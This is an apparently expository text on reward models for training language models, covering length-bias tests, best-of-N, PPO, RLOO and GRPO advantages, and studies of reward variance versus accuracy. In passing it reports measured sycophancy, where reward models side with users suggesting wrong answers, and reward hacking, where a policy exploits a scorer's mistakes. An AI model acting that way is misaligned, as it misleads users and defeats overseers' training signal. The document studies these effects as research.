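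*Judging the Judges* uses two sets of pairs to separate length from quality, which neither number does. In the first, a language model expands an answer without adding any facts, so the longer version shouldn't win. In the second, a program cuts a complete answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version should win. A scorer that only measures length chooses the longer text in both sets. The three language-model judges tested chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the cut pairs but also leaned toward the padded versions. The test used only 75 pairs, and anyone can build a similar set in an afternoon.

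*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test of length bias that uses school mathematics problems. Each problem has a wrong answer and two correct ones, one of ordinary length (171 words on average) and one padded to 477 words. An unbiased scorer should rank each correct version above the wrong answer equally often. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa did no better than guessing with the ordinary version, but it usually ranked the padded version above the wrong answer.

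Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias. They gave long correct answers low scores, sometimes lower than those of short wrong ones. A team that balances its data by length should therefore run the probe both before and after doing so.

Fein and colleagues also found a cheap repair. They averaged the network's last-layer vectors for the padded answers, did the same for the ordinary ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is an answer's vector, the repair removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

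$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For example, if $p$ = (1, 0), the vector (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). When the scoring head is a plain weighted sum, removing the component along $p$ from the head's weights once has the same effect, so the repair adds no computation to scoring.

On RewardBench 2, the repair reduced the correlation between length and score for OpenAssistant's DeBERTa from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over five reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the five models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, average accuracy was about the same before the repair (62.1%) and after it (62.8%).

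The same approach can uncover other biases. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Removing a single direction reduced this bias too, but it did not work for flattery, where a model sides with a user who suggests a wrong answer. On questions the models could otherwise judge correctly, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa did this 63% of the time and the best of the five models did it 24% of the time. Attempts to remove this bias also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

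### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

All the tests so far use other models' answers. In policy training or best-of-N, a reward model ranks several answers from one policy. These tend to resemble each other more than answers from different models do, so accuracy will probably be lower. The 15 human votes don't measure this either, because each compared answers from two different language models.

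To test the reward model, the policy generates two answers to each held-out prompt from the product, and a person picks the better one without seeing the scores. With 200 prompts, the reward model's rate of agreement with the person has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is enough to tell a useful reward model from a useless one, but not to choose between two good ones.

If a program can check the answers, the test doesn't need human labelers. Frick and colleagues provide 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all marked right or wrong, and a project can build a similar set by sampling answers from its own policy. The useful measure is how often the reward model's top-scoring answer is right, compared with an answer picked at random.

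The choice of policy affects what such a test can show. Malik and colleagues first generated answers with several well-trained models, but so many of the 16 answers to each prompt were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. They switched to a weaker model so that they could tell the reward models apart. The same finding can still be useful to a team with a fixed policy, because if nearly all of the policy's answers are already correct, a better reward model can improve them only slightly.

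The test also goes out of date as policy training changes the answers. A reward model that ranked the early answers well may misjudge later ones, so it helps to label a fresh batch partway through. Even a good result at every stage doesn't guarantee a better policy, because the policy's quality depends on more than the reward model's accuracy.

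## Using the scores to train the policy

Best-of-N uses a trained reward model's scores to pick the highest-scoring of several complete answers, while policy gradient methods use the scores to change the policy's weights. Policy gradient methods need more memory than best-of-N and are more sensitive to small errors in the scores.

### How a score changes the policy

Training looks for a policy that scores well on average without moving too far from its starting point:

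$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers, and the second is the KL penalty with strength $\beta$. Ordinary training would work out how the score changes as the answer changes slightly, but an answer is a series of discrete tokens, and no token can change slightly. Policy gradient methods treat the score as a plain number instead. They subtract a baseline from it to get an advantage $A$, then move the weights in the direction

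$$A\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction that most increases the quantity after it. A positive advantage therefore makes the sampled answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a policy answers "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. It samples "No", which gets an advantage of +1. With a step size of 0.5, the update raises the network's raw output for "No" by 0.3 and lowers the one for "Yes" by the same amount, so the probability of "No" rises to 55%. With an advantage of −1, it would have fallen to 27%. Real updates are much smaller.

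*What Broke & Why* (2026) goes through a full training step, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the software records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores the answers.
3. The algorithm turns the scores into advantages.
4. The policy and its frozen copy each read the answers again to compute current and starting probabilities.
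5. The optimiser updates the policy's weights.
6. The software copies the new weights to the program that generates answers.

Recording the probabilities and copying the weights are easy to overlook. Without the copying, the generator would keep producing answers from an outdated policy.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N needs only the policy and the scorer in memory, with no gradients or optimiser state. An 8-billion-parameter policy takes 16 gigabytes and the small DeBERTa encoder takes 0.4 gigabytes, so both fit on a 24-gigabyte card.

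A sensible first step is to try best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the policy writes a good answer 10% of the time, at least one of the 16 will be good with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. A perfect reward model would always select a good answer when there is one, but a real one will sometimes select a worse answer. If people don't prefer the selected answers to random ones, training the policy on the same scores is unlikely to help.

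The drawback is that the policy must generate 16 answers to every user's prompt. One remedy is to fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, so that it writes similar ones on the first attempt. For tasks with checkable answers, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a version that discards failed attempts and trains on the rest. Unlike a policy gradient, this method never directly makes bad answers less likely.

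### PPO and its four networks

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the policy, its frozen copy (the reference), the reward model and a critic. The critic reads an unfinished answer and predicts the final reward, which lets PPO give each token its own advantage. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, write the advantage of token $t$ as

$$A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\,\delta_{t+\ell}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

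where $V_t$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward at that token. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ control how much later rewards and predictions count. If both are 1, the predictions in between cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus $V_t$. For a final reward of 1.2, a token has an advantage of +0.4 if the critic predicted 0.8 before it, and −0.3 if the critic predicted 1.5.

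PPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. An example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) passes over 128 answers four times in groups of 16, which makes 32 updates. By the later ones, the policy differs from the one that wrote the answers. PPO limits the effect with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's current probability to its recorded one, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

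With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and a recorded probability of 0.10 gains nothing more once its probability passes 0.12.

### RLOO and GRPO

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drop the critic. They sample a group of answers to the same prompt and use the group's scores as the baseline. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other answers. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

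$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1.0, so they differ from it by 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The average squared difference is 0.375, and its square root, 0.61, is the standard deviation.

| Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

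Software that divides the sum of squares by 3 instead of 4 would give GRPO advantages of 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71.

The RLOO advantages are the differences from the group average multiplied by 4/3. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the two baselines always give advantages that differ only by a constant factor, so the main difference between the methods is that GRPO divides by the spread. Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a wrong number in the best answer becomes more likely along with everything else in it.

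Adding 5 to every score gives 7.0, 6.0, 5.5 and 5.5. The average also rises by 5, to 6.0, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry model does not affect the advantages. Doubling every score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but doubles RLOO's. Changing the reward model may therefore require a new value of $\beta$ with RLOO.

The table below shows the memory needed for weights, gradients and Adam's averages when the policy has 8 billion parameters. It uses the earlier figures of 16 bytes per trainable parameter and 2 per frozen one, and assumes the critic is as large as the policy.

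| Method | With an 8-billion-parameter scorer | With DeBERTa-v3-base |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| PPO | 288 GB | 272 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO | 160 GB | 144 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO with a LoRA policy | 32 GB | 16 GB |

LoRA saves so much memory partly because the frozen weights also serve as the reference model when the software switches the adapter off. Generation also needs memory for stored attention vectors, which in Llama 3.1 8B take about 0.13 gigabytes for a 1,024-token answer, or 4.3 gigabytes for 32 such answers at once. A 24-gigabyte card can therefore run GRPO with an encoder, but only in small batches and only if generation and training share one copy of the weights.

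In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a larger policy, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, on a single workstation GPU. They used GRPO with LoRA and stored the frozen weights at reduced precision. A large language model judged the answers against written criteria, and the policy's accuracy on heart-related questions rose from 0.362 to 0.502.

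### When dividing by the spread amplifies noise

Now suppose the four scores are 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005. GRPO's advantages are again 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best answer now has a 50.4% chance of beating the worst, compared with 82% in the first group. The policy still gets an equally strong push, so if the score differences are only noise in the reward model, it learns that noise.

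With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of equal scores has no effect on the policy. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that such a group wastes the compute used to generate it. A learned scorer almost never gives exact ties, so an uninformative group can still change the policy and make it worse. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of the update. The bound quadruples if the variance of the scores falls to a quarter and the noise stays the same.

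*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO with and without the division, using a Bradley–Terry style reward to train Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. It also raised the win rate on creative writing prompts from another test from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the error ranges overlapped slightly. The division made little difference in mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong.

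*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a more extreme case. The policy recommended items, and the reward for each was the share of people who had named it. After division by the group's spread, recommending an item that one of 40 people had named could count as much as recommending one that all 40 had named. In one run, KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But with a different model and a control on length, training with the same reward went normally, and dividing by the spread helped.

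Leaving out the division is the safer default for a small, noisy reward model. Dividing by the spread over the whole batch instead keeps the advantages at a steady size without magnifying the small score differences in near-tied groups. A third option is to raise the small constant that most software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Raising it to 0.1 would reduce the top advantage from 1.63 to 0.09 in the near-tied group, but only to 1.40 in the original group.

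### Connecting a small encoder to a large policy

The policy and the encoder usually have different tokenisers, the programs that split text into numbered tokens, so the same number can stand for different text in each model. The training loop must turn the policy's tokens back into text, remove any end markers, add the encoder's template and tokenise the result with the encoder's tokeniser. The two sets of tokens don't have to match, because the encoder returns one score for the whole answer. NVIDIA's software supports this by giving the reward model its own tokeniser, batch size and graphics card.

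Length is a bigger problem. An encoder that reads only 512 tokens can't score anything after them, but the advantage applies to every token the policy wrote. If an answer gets a high score for a good opening and then rambles for 300 tokens past the cutoff, training makes the rambling more likely too. The simplest protection is to limit the length of the policy's answers so that prompt and answer fit in the scorer's context, with some margin because the two models' tokenisers can give different counts for the same text. ModernBERT's 8,192-token context avoids the problem for most tasks. Answers cut off by the length limit can get a fixed low score so that the policy isn't rewarded for fragments.

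An encoder can easily score answers in batches. With 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt, a training step produces 1,024 answers, or about 524,000 tokens if each answer is 512 tokens long. At the RTX 4090 speeds Warner and colleagues measured, ModernBERT-base would score them in about 4 seconds and ModernBERT-large in about 10. Dropout must be off during scoring because it randomly changes the scores, and GRPO could turn those differences into full-sized advantages.

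Many projects also rescale scores or cap extreme ones. Rescaling by a fixed constant keeps RLOO advantages in a familiar range, but GRPO cancels it. Capping matters more, because one extreme score can distort the advantages under either method. If the best answer in the example scored 10 instead of 2, its RLOO advantage would rise from 1.33 to 9.33, and it could dominate the batch. Its GRPO advantage could not exceed 1.73, the maximum for a group of four, but the second answer's advantage would fall from 0 to −0.49.

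The cap should apply after subtracting the group's average. A cap of 3 on the raw scores would turn 7.0, 6.0, 5.5 and 5.5 into four equal scores and erase the signal, only because that prompt has a high offset.

*GOPO* (2026) avoids extreme values by training on the ranks of the scores. A policy trained this way reached ordinary GRPO's final validation reward in fewer steps. At that point, GPT-5 preferred its answers to those of the fully trained GRPO policy 53% of the time on general chat and 50% on summaries. Ranks don't help with near-ties, though, because a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1.

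### Time spent on generation and scoring

Generation usually takes most of a training step. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed Llama 3.1 8B on eight A40 GPUs in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*. Generation took 64% to 82% of each step, with the share increasing as the length limit rose, because the whole batch had to wait for a few very long answers. Gholipour and colleagues measured lower shares, 49% and 58%, on workloads with shorter answers.

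Measurements of scoring time are scarcer, but the reference model does similar work when it processes the finished answers. In *T2SPO* (2026), which trained a shopping agent, that pass took 5.4% of each step. A comparable pass took 8.0% in *RELACE* (2026), where generation took 57%. A reward model as large as the policy would probably take a similar share. An encoder that needs a ninetieth of the operations should take less than 1%, so replacing a large scorer with an encoder saves a lot of memory but little time.

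A separate card is hard to justify for an encoder reward model, because the card would sit idle for most of each step. It makes more sense for a large decoder. Yan and colleagues reserved one of eight cards for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which processed each answer in chunks while the policy was still generating it. Together with carrying unfinished answers over to the next step, this made PPO 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast. An encoder can't reuse its work on earlier chunks in the same way, because each new token changes the vectors of the tokens before it, but it can still score each answer as soon as the policy finishes it.

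The reward model can run on a CPU if batches are small. The UltraFeedback DeBERTa scored about 1.6 answers per second in its RewardBench 2 run. At that speed, 64 answers would take 40 seconds and 1,024 would take about 11 minutes. Scoring the larger batch would probably take longer than generating it.

### Small scorers inside GRPO

In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) used a small network to score similarity in GRPO. They trained the policy to answer questions from Italy's medical school entrance exam and explain its answers. The policy was an Italian version of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which they had first trained on textbooks and tutors' explanations.

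The scorer turned the policy's and the tutor's explanations into embeddings and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Explanations of exam questions all have fairly similar embeddings, so Pappone and colleagues subtracted the policy's explanation's similarity to an average embedding and multiplied the result by 4. An explanation with a similarity of 0.85 to the tutor's and 0.65 to the average would earn 0.8. The policy could earn further rewards for the right answer, the required format and written reasoning.

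They ran 1,000 steps with six answers per prompt and a rank-32 LoRA policy. Three language models then compared explanations from the different policies, and the results became Elo ratings:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| GRPO with embedding similarity | 1554 |
| GRPO with embedding similarity and word overlap | 1542 |
| GRPO with word overlap | 1507 |
| Textbook training only | 1504 |
| GRPO with a language model as judge | 1481 |
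| Starting model | 1467 |

A 47-point lead over word overlap means winning about 57% of comparisons. The gain was in the explanations, since accuracy on reasoning questions was nearly the same, at 0.581 with embedding similarity and 0.580 with either word overlap or the judge.

Pappone and colleagues describe the scorer as an encoder, but the model they name, Qwen3-0.6B, belongs to a family of decoders. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using small embedding models in GRPO than for using encoders in particular. Summing the rewards without weights may also have caused noise. If all six answers are correct, are well formatted and include reasoning, their rewards differ only in similarity, and GRPO enlarges even tiny differences.

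Scoring answers by their similarity to a reference requires a reference answer for every training prompt, and no answer can score higher than the reference itself. A clearer explanation than the tutor's, or a correct one that uses another method, can lose points for being different, while one that copies the tutor's wording but gets a number wrong may lose very few. A reward model trained on preference pairs needs no reference and can score an answer above anything the tutor wrote, but it has to judge correctness from the text alone.

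Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, tested a scorer in between, PrefBERT, which is a ModernBERT encoder with 150 million parameters. They trained it on about 19,000 rated examples to predict the quality rating of a new answer, given a reference answer. They then used PrefBERT and three other scorers to train Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on general questions and writing tasks. The table shows GPT-4's average ratings of the policies' answers on a scale of 1 to 5.

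| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 3-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Preference-trained 3-billion-parameter model | 3.79 | 3.99 |

PrefBERT nearly matched a reward model 20 times its size, and Li and colleagues note that policies trained with the larger model wrote longer answers, which may have inflated their ratings. This result is better evidence than the exam experiment for using an encoder in a GRPO loop. Rewarding plain similarity to the reference made both policies worse than no training, perhaps because general questions have many good answers that look nothing like the reference. A project that has reference answers should therefore also collect a few thousand quality ratings, unless its answers have to follow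 the references closely.

### Using the reward model as PPO's critic

PPO's critic predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer, so a reward model that could score unfinished answers might also serve as the critic. Ordinary reward models can't do this: in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), a standard Llama 3.1 8B reward model picked the better answer 51.1% of the time when its output was read halfway through each answer.

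Nikulkov added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. If $r_k$ is the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score, the extra loss for each answer is

$$0.01\sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_K)^2 + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2$$

The first term pulls every intermediate output toward the final score, and the second pulls each output toward the next one. Both treat the later value as fixed, so each changes only the earlier output. Accuracy halfway through rose to 84.7%, while accuracy at the end stayed at about 92.5%. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score fell sharply at that token.

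In PPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, one frozen model of this kind replaced both the reward model and the critic. Peak memory fell from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds, while scores from a separate reward model stayed similar. A variant that trains a LoRA adapter as the critic saved as much memory but no time. The direct comparison of answers used this variant. Gemini 3 Pro preferred its answers 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's 34.3%, effectively a tie.

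The method works for a decoder from the policy's family, but not for a small encoder. A critic must predict without seeing later tokens, and an encoder's vector for each token already reflects the tokens after it. Running the encoder separately on each partial answer would avoid this, but a 500-token answer would need 500 passes. If the encoder used a different tokeniser, its predictions would also be hard to match to the policy's tokens.

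Small decoders also benefit less. Halfway accuracy reached only 63.5% with 0.6 billion parameters and 57.6% with 1.7 billion. Nikulkov compared the method with ordinary PPO but not with GRPO or RLOO, which already work without a critic. GRPO and RLOO are the practical choice for a project whose scorer is an encoder.

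## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

Most tests of a reward model measure how often it ranks answers correctly. Choosing the most accurate reward model usually works for best-of-N, but often doesn't for policy gradient methods. Since 2024, several teams have obtained better policies from reward models that did worse on accuracy tests.

### The accuracy paradox

In an early paper on this question, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They fine-tuned Longformer, an encoder for long texts, to judge whether answers were relevant, factual and complete. They saved checkpoints from many points in its training, some after only two steps, and ran PPO against them. The policies were three sizes of T5, an older family of Google language models,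 trained to write long answers to ambiguous questions. The result held for all three qualities and all three model sizes.

Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting. But none of the reward models they used for training was highly accurate, and neither were the separate ones they used to judge the finished policies.

| Quality | Accuracy of the scorers | Accuracy of the judge |
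|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

Each judge was less than one point more accurate than the best scorer in its row. The judges were wrong on 22% to 30% of their test items, so a small difference between two policies' grades is weak evidence that one policy is better.

Chance could also explain the result, because Chen and colleagues list one random seed and report no repeated runs. If ten scorers produced equally good policies, the most accurate scorer would come first only one time in ten. They also acknowledge using a single dataset and a single scorer architecture. Their results are a reason not to assume that the most accurate scorer is best, but they are weak evidence that extra accuracy does harm.

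One possible cause is how much the rewards varied. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one did, but for factuality it gave less variable rewards.

### How close scores slow training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out why the spread of the scores matters. Their central quantity is the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ is

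$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x))^2\big]$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so two scorers can have the same accuracy and very different variances.

Take a prompt with three possible answers and a policy that stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the gradient of the average score with respect to answer $i$'s logit is

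$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

The table compares two scorers that rank the answers identically. The policy starts by giving each answer a probability of one third.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.0033, 0, −0.0033 | 0.33, 0, −0.33 |
| Reward variance | 0.000067 | 0.67 |
| Probability of the best answer after a step of size 1 | 33.4% | 44.8% |

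Both scorers are perfectly accurate, but A's gradient is a hundredth the size of B's. With very small steps and no KL penalty, the policy would take 100 times as long to reach the same point with A as with B.

With a KL penalty, the difference remains however long training continues. At $\beta$ = 0.05, the value Razin and colleagues used, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives the best answer a probability of 40% with scorer A and almost 100% with scorer B.

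Real language models share their weights across all answers, so the exact calculation no longer applies. Razin and colleagues prove a weaker result for them. The training time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{c}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on the size of the rise, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. Between scorers A and B the variance differs by a factor of 10,000, so the bound differs by a factor of about 22, less than the true factor of 100.

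In the proof, a low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. Because the policy barely moves, the bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the scorer's own.

A high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, and the bound doesn't show whether the policy moves in a good direction. For policies with a separate logit for every answer, however, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate scorer can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while one that puts a good answer far ahead and ranks all the others in reverse order can work quickly if the policy already writes that answer fairly often. With 1,000 possible answers, the second scorer ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

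Multiplying scorer A's outputs by 100 would turn it into scorer B, apart from a constant. In practice, rescaling helps much less than this example suggests. The Adam optimiser already divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of a uniform difference in scale. A real run also estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. If their scores are close together, most of that estimate may be noise, and rescaling enlarges the noise too. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends.

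### Six scorers for one policy

Razin and colleagues then tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, an open decoder, after supervised fine-tuning. They used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the gold reward and relabeled UltraFeedback with it. They then trained five Bradley–Terry reward models on about 33,000 prompts each. The share of training pairs that came from the policy itself was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

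The sixth scorer was the gold reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts. It still ranked every pair correctly, but the policy could learn almost nothing from those prompts. Razin and colleagues trained the policy using RLOO with two answers per prompt, and repeated the runs three times.

They first put the scorers on a common scale by dividing each one's outputs by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. Every scorer's total variance is then 1, and its reward variance is roughly the share of that total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary and the RLOO baseline cancels. The experiment therefore compares how much of each scorer's variation the policy can use.

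After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

In the first couple of epochs, training the policy with a trained scorer raised the gold reward more than training it with the gold reward itself. Only about 26% of the gold reward's variation was between answers to the same prompt, compared with 63% for the scorer trained entirely on the policy's own answers. The advantage was temporary, because with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner under the trained scorers and could fall. Policies trained with accurate scorers also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

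These correlations rest on only six scorers, so a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.98. Razin and colleagues also ran four variants with a smaller policy, and variance alone predicted the gold reward much less well in all of them.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
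| Pythia 1B, another way of scaling scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 1B, another gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on the scorers' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The last column averages variance with accuracy on both the policy's answers and UltraFeedback's. It has the highest correlation in every row, so the case for considering variance and accuracy together is stronger than for variance alone. In the last experiment, the five trained scorers had very similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so any correlation with variance would have been hard to detect.

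The correlations for accuracy are low partly because of how the experiments were designed. Each experiment includes a scorer with perfect accuracy but deliberately shrunken scores, and with only six points, this one scorer lowers the correlation. Accuracy may predict the result better among ordinary scorers.

### Training the scorer on the policy's own answers

The five trained scorers also show how much accuracy depends on which model wrote the test's answers. On-policy accuracy here is accuracy on pairs of Pythia's own answers, and off-policy accuracy is accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers, which other models wrote. The gold reward labels both sets.

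| Share of training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| A quarter | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Half | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Three-quarters | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| All | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The first scorer would rank highest on a benchmark made from other models' answers, although it was the least accurate on the text it had to score during training. Razin and colleagues report that scorers like this one, with high off-policy and low on-policy accuracy, trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the scorer's mistakes.

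Training on a mix of the two sources, with half the pairs from the policy, raised on-policy accuracy by 5.3 of the 7.3 points available and lowered off-policy accuracy by only 0.4 points. With Pythia 1B, replacing a quarter of the pairs with pairs from the policy raised on-policy accuracy from 55.3% to 61.4%.

On-policy pairs also doubled the reward variance, probably because a reward model trained on many of the policy's answers learns to distinguish between them. In these experiments, using such pairs was the most practical way to raise the variance. Razin and colleagues mention training for a larger margin between preferred and rejected answers as another possibility, but the best method remains an open question.

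In these experiments a model labeled the new pairs for free. Paying people to label 5,000 on-policy pairs would cost $1,500 to $3,350 at the prices given earlier. A project that already has a large public dataset would probably gain more from spending its labeling budget on on-policy pairs than on more answers from other models.

### Public scorers and GRPO

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters and scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the first RewardBench. With RLOO, the best reward model depended on the policy. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the reward model that scored 74.5 on RewardBench raised the gold reward by 0.32, compared with 0.28 for the two that scored near 90. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the reward model that scored 90.9 did best.

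Accuracy still mattered. The reward model with the lowest on-policy accuracy had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score almost every time, but the smallest rise in gold reward for four of the six policies.

GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread, which might change the result. The table shows the gains in gold reward when Razin and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with GRPO.

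| Scorer | RewardBench score | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 90.9 | 0.067 | 0.281 | 0.159 |
| GRM, Gemma 2, 2 billion | 88.4 | 0.131 | 0.290 | 0.150 |
| RM-Tulu-V2, 8 billion | 74.5 | 0.101 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma, 2 billion | 65.4 | 0.080 | 0.279 | 0.140 |

The best scorer again depended on the policy, though the differences in the middle policy column are within the margin of error. Reward variance did not predict the gold reward. For Pythia 1B, the 2-billion-parameter GRM had the lowest variance but gave the largest gain.

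These runs are a poor test of whether variance matters under GRPO. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt, and with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation always produces one positive and one negative advantage of the same size. A score gap of 0.01 then has the same effect as a gap of 2. They also ran GRPO only with public scorers, not with the six whose variance they had controlled.

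*MMR1* (2025), a project on models that reason about images and text, proves that under a basic policy gradient the guaranteed improvement from a prompt is proportional to the reward variance, and extends the analysis to GRPO. But it uses the result to choose training prompts, not to compare reward models. With GRPO, low reward variance is therefore better seen as a risk of amplified noise than as a cause of slow training.

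### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it would always pick the same answer with scorer A as with scorer B. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-N, because it ranks the best answer in every sample first.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a scorer's mistakes affect its top choice. Suppose four answers have the true order A, B, C, D. One scorer ranks them D, A, B, C and another ranks them A, D, C, B. Both get three of the six pairs right, for 50% accuracy, but the first picks the worst answer and the second picks the best. Tests that require picking the best of several answers, as most of RewardBench 2 does, are closer to the actual task.

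Malik and colleagues measured how well RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results. A supervised fine-tuned model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt was selected. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its selected answers was 0.87, so the benchmark accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in those averages.

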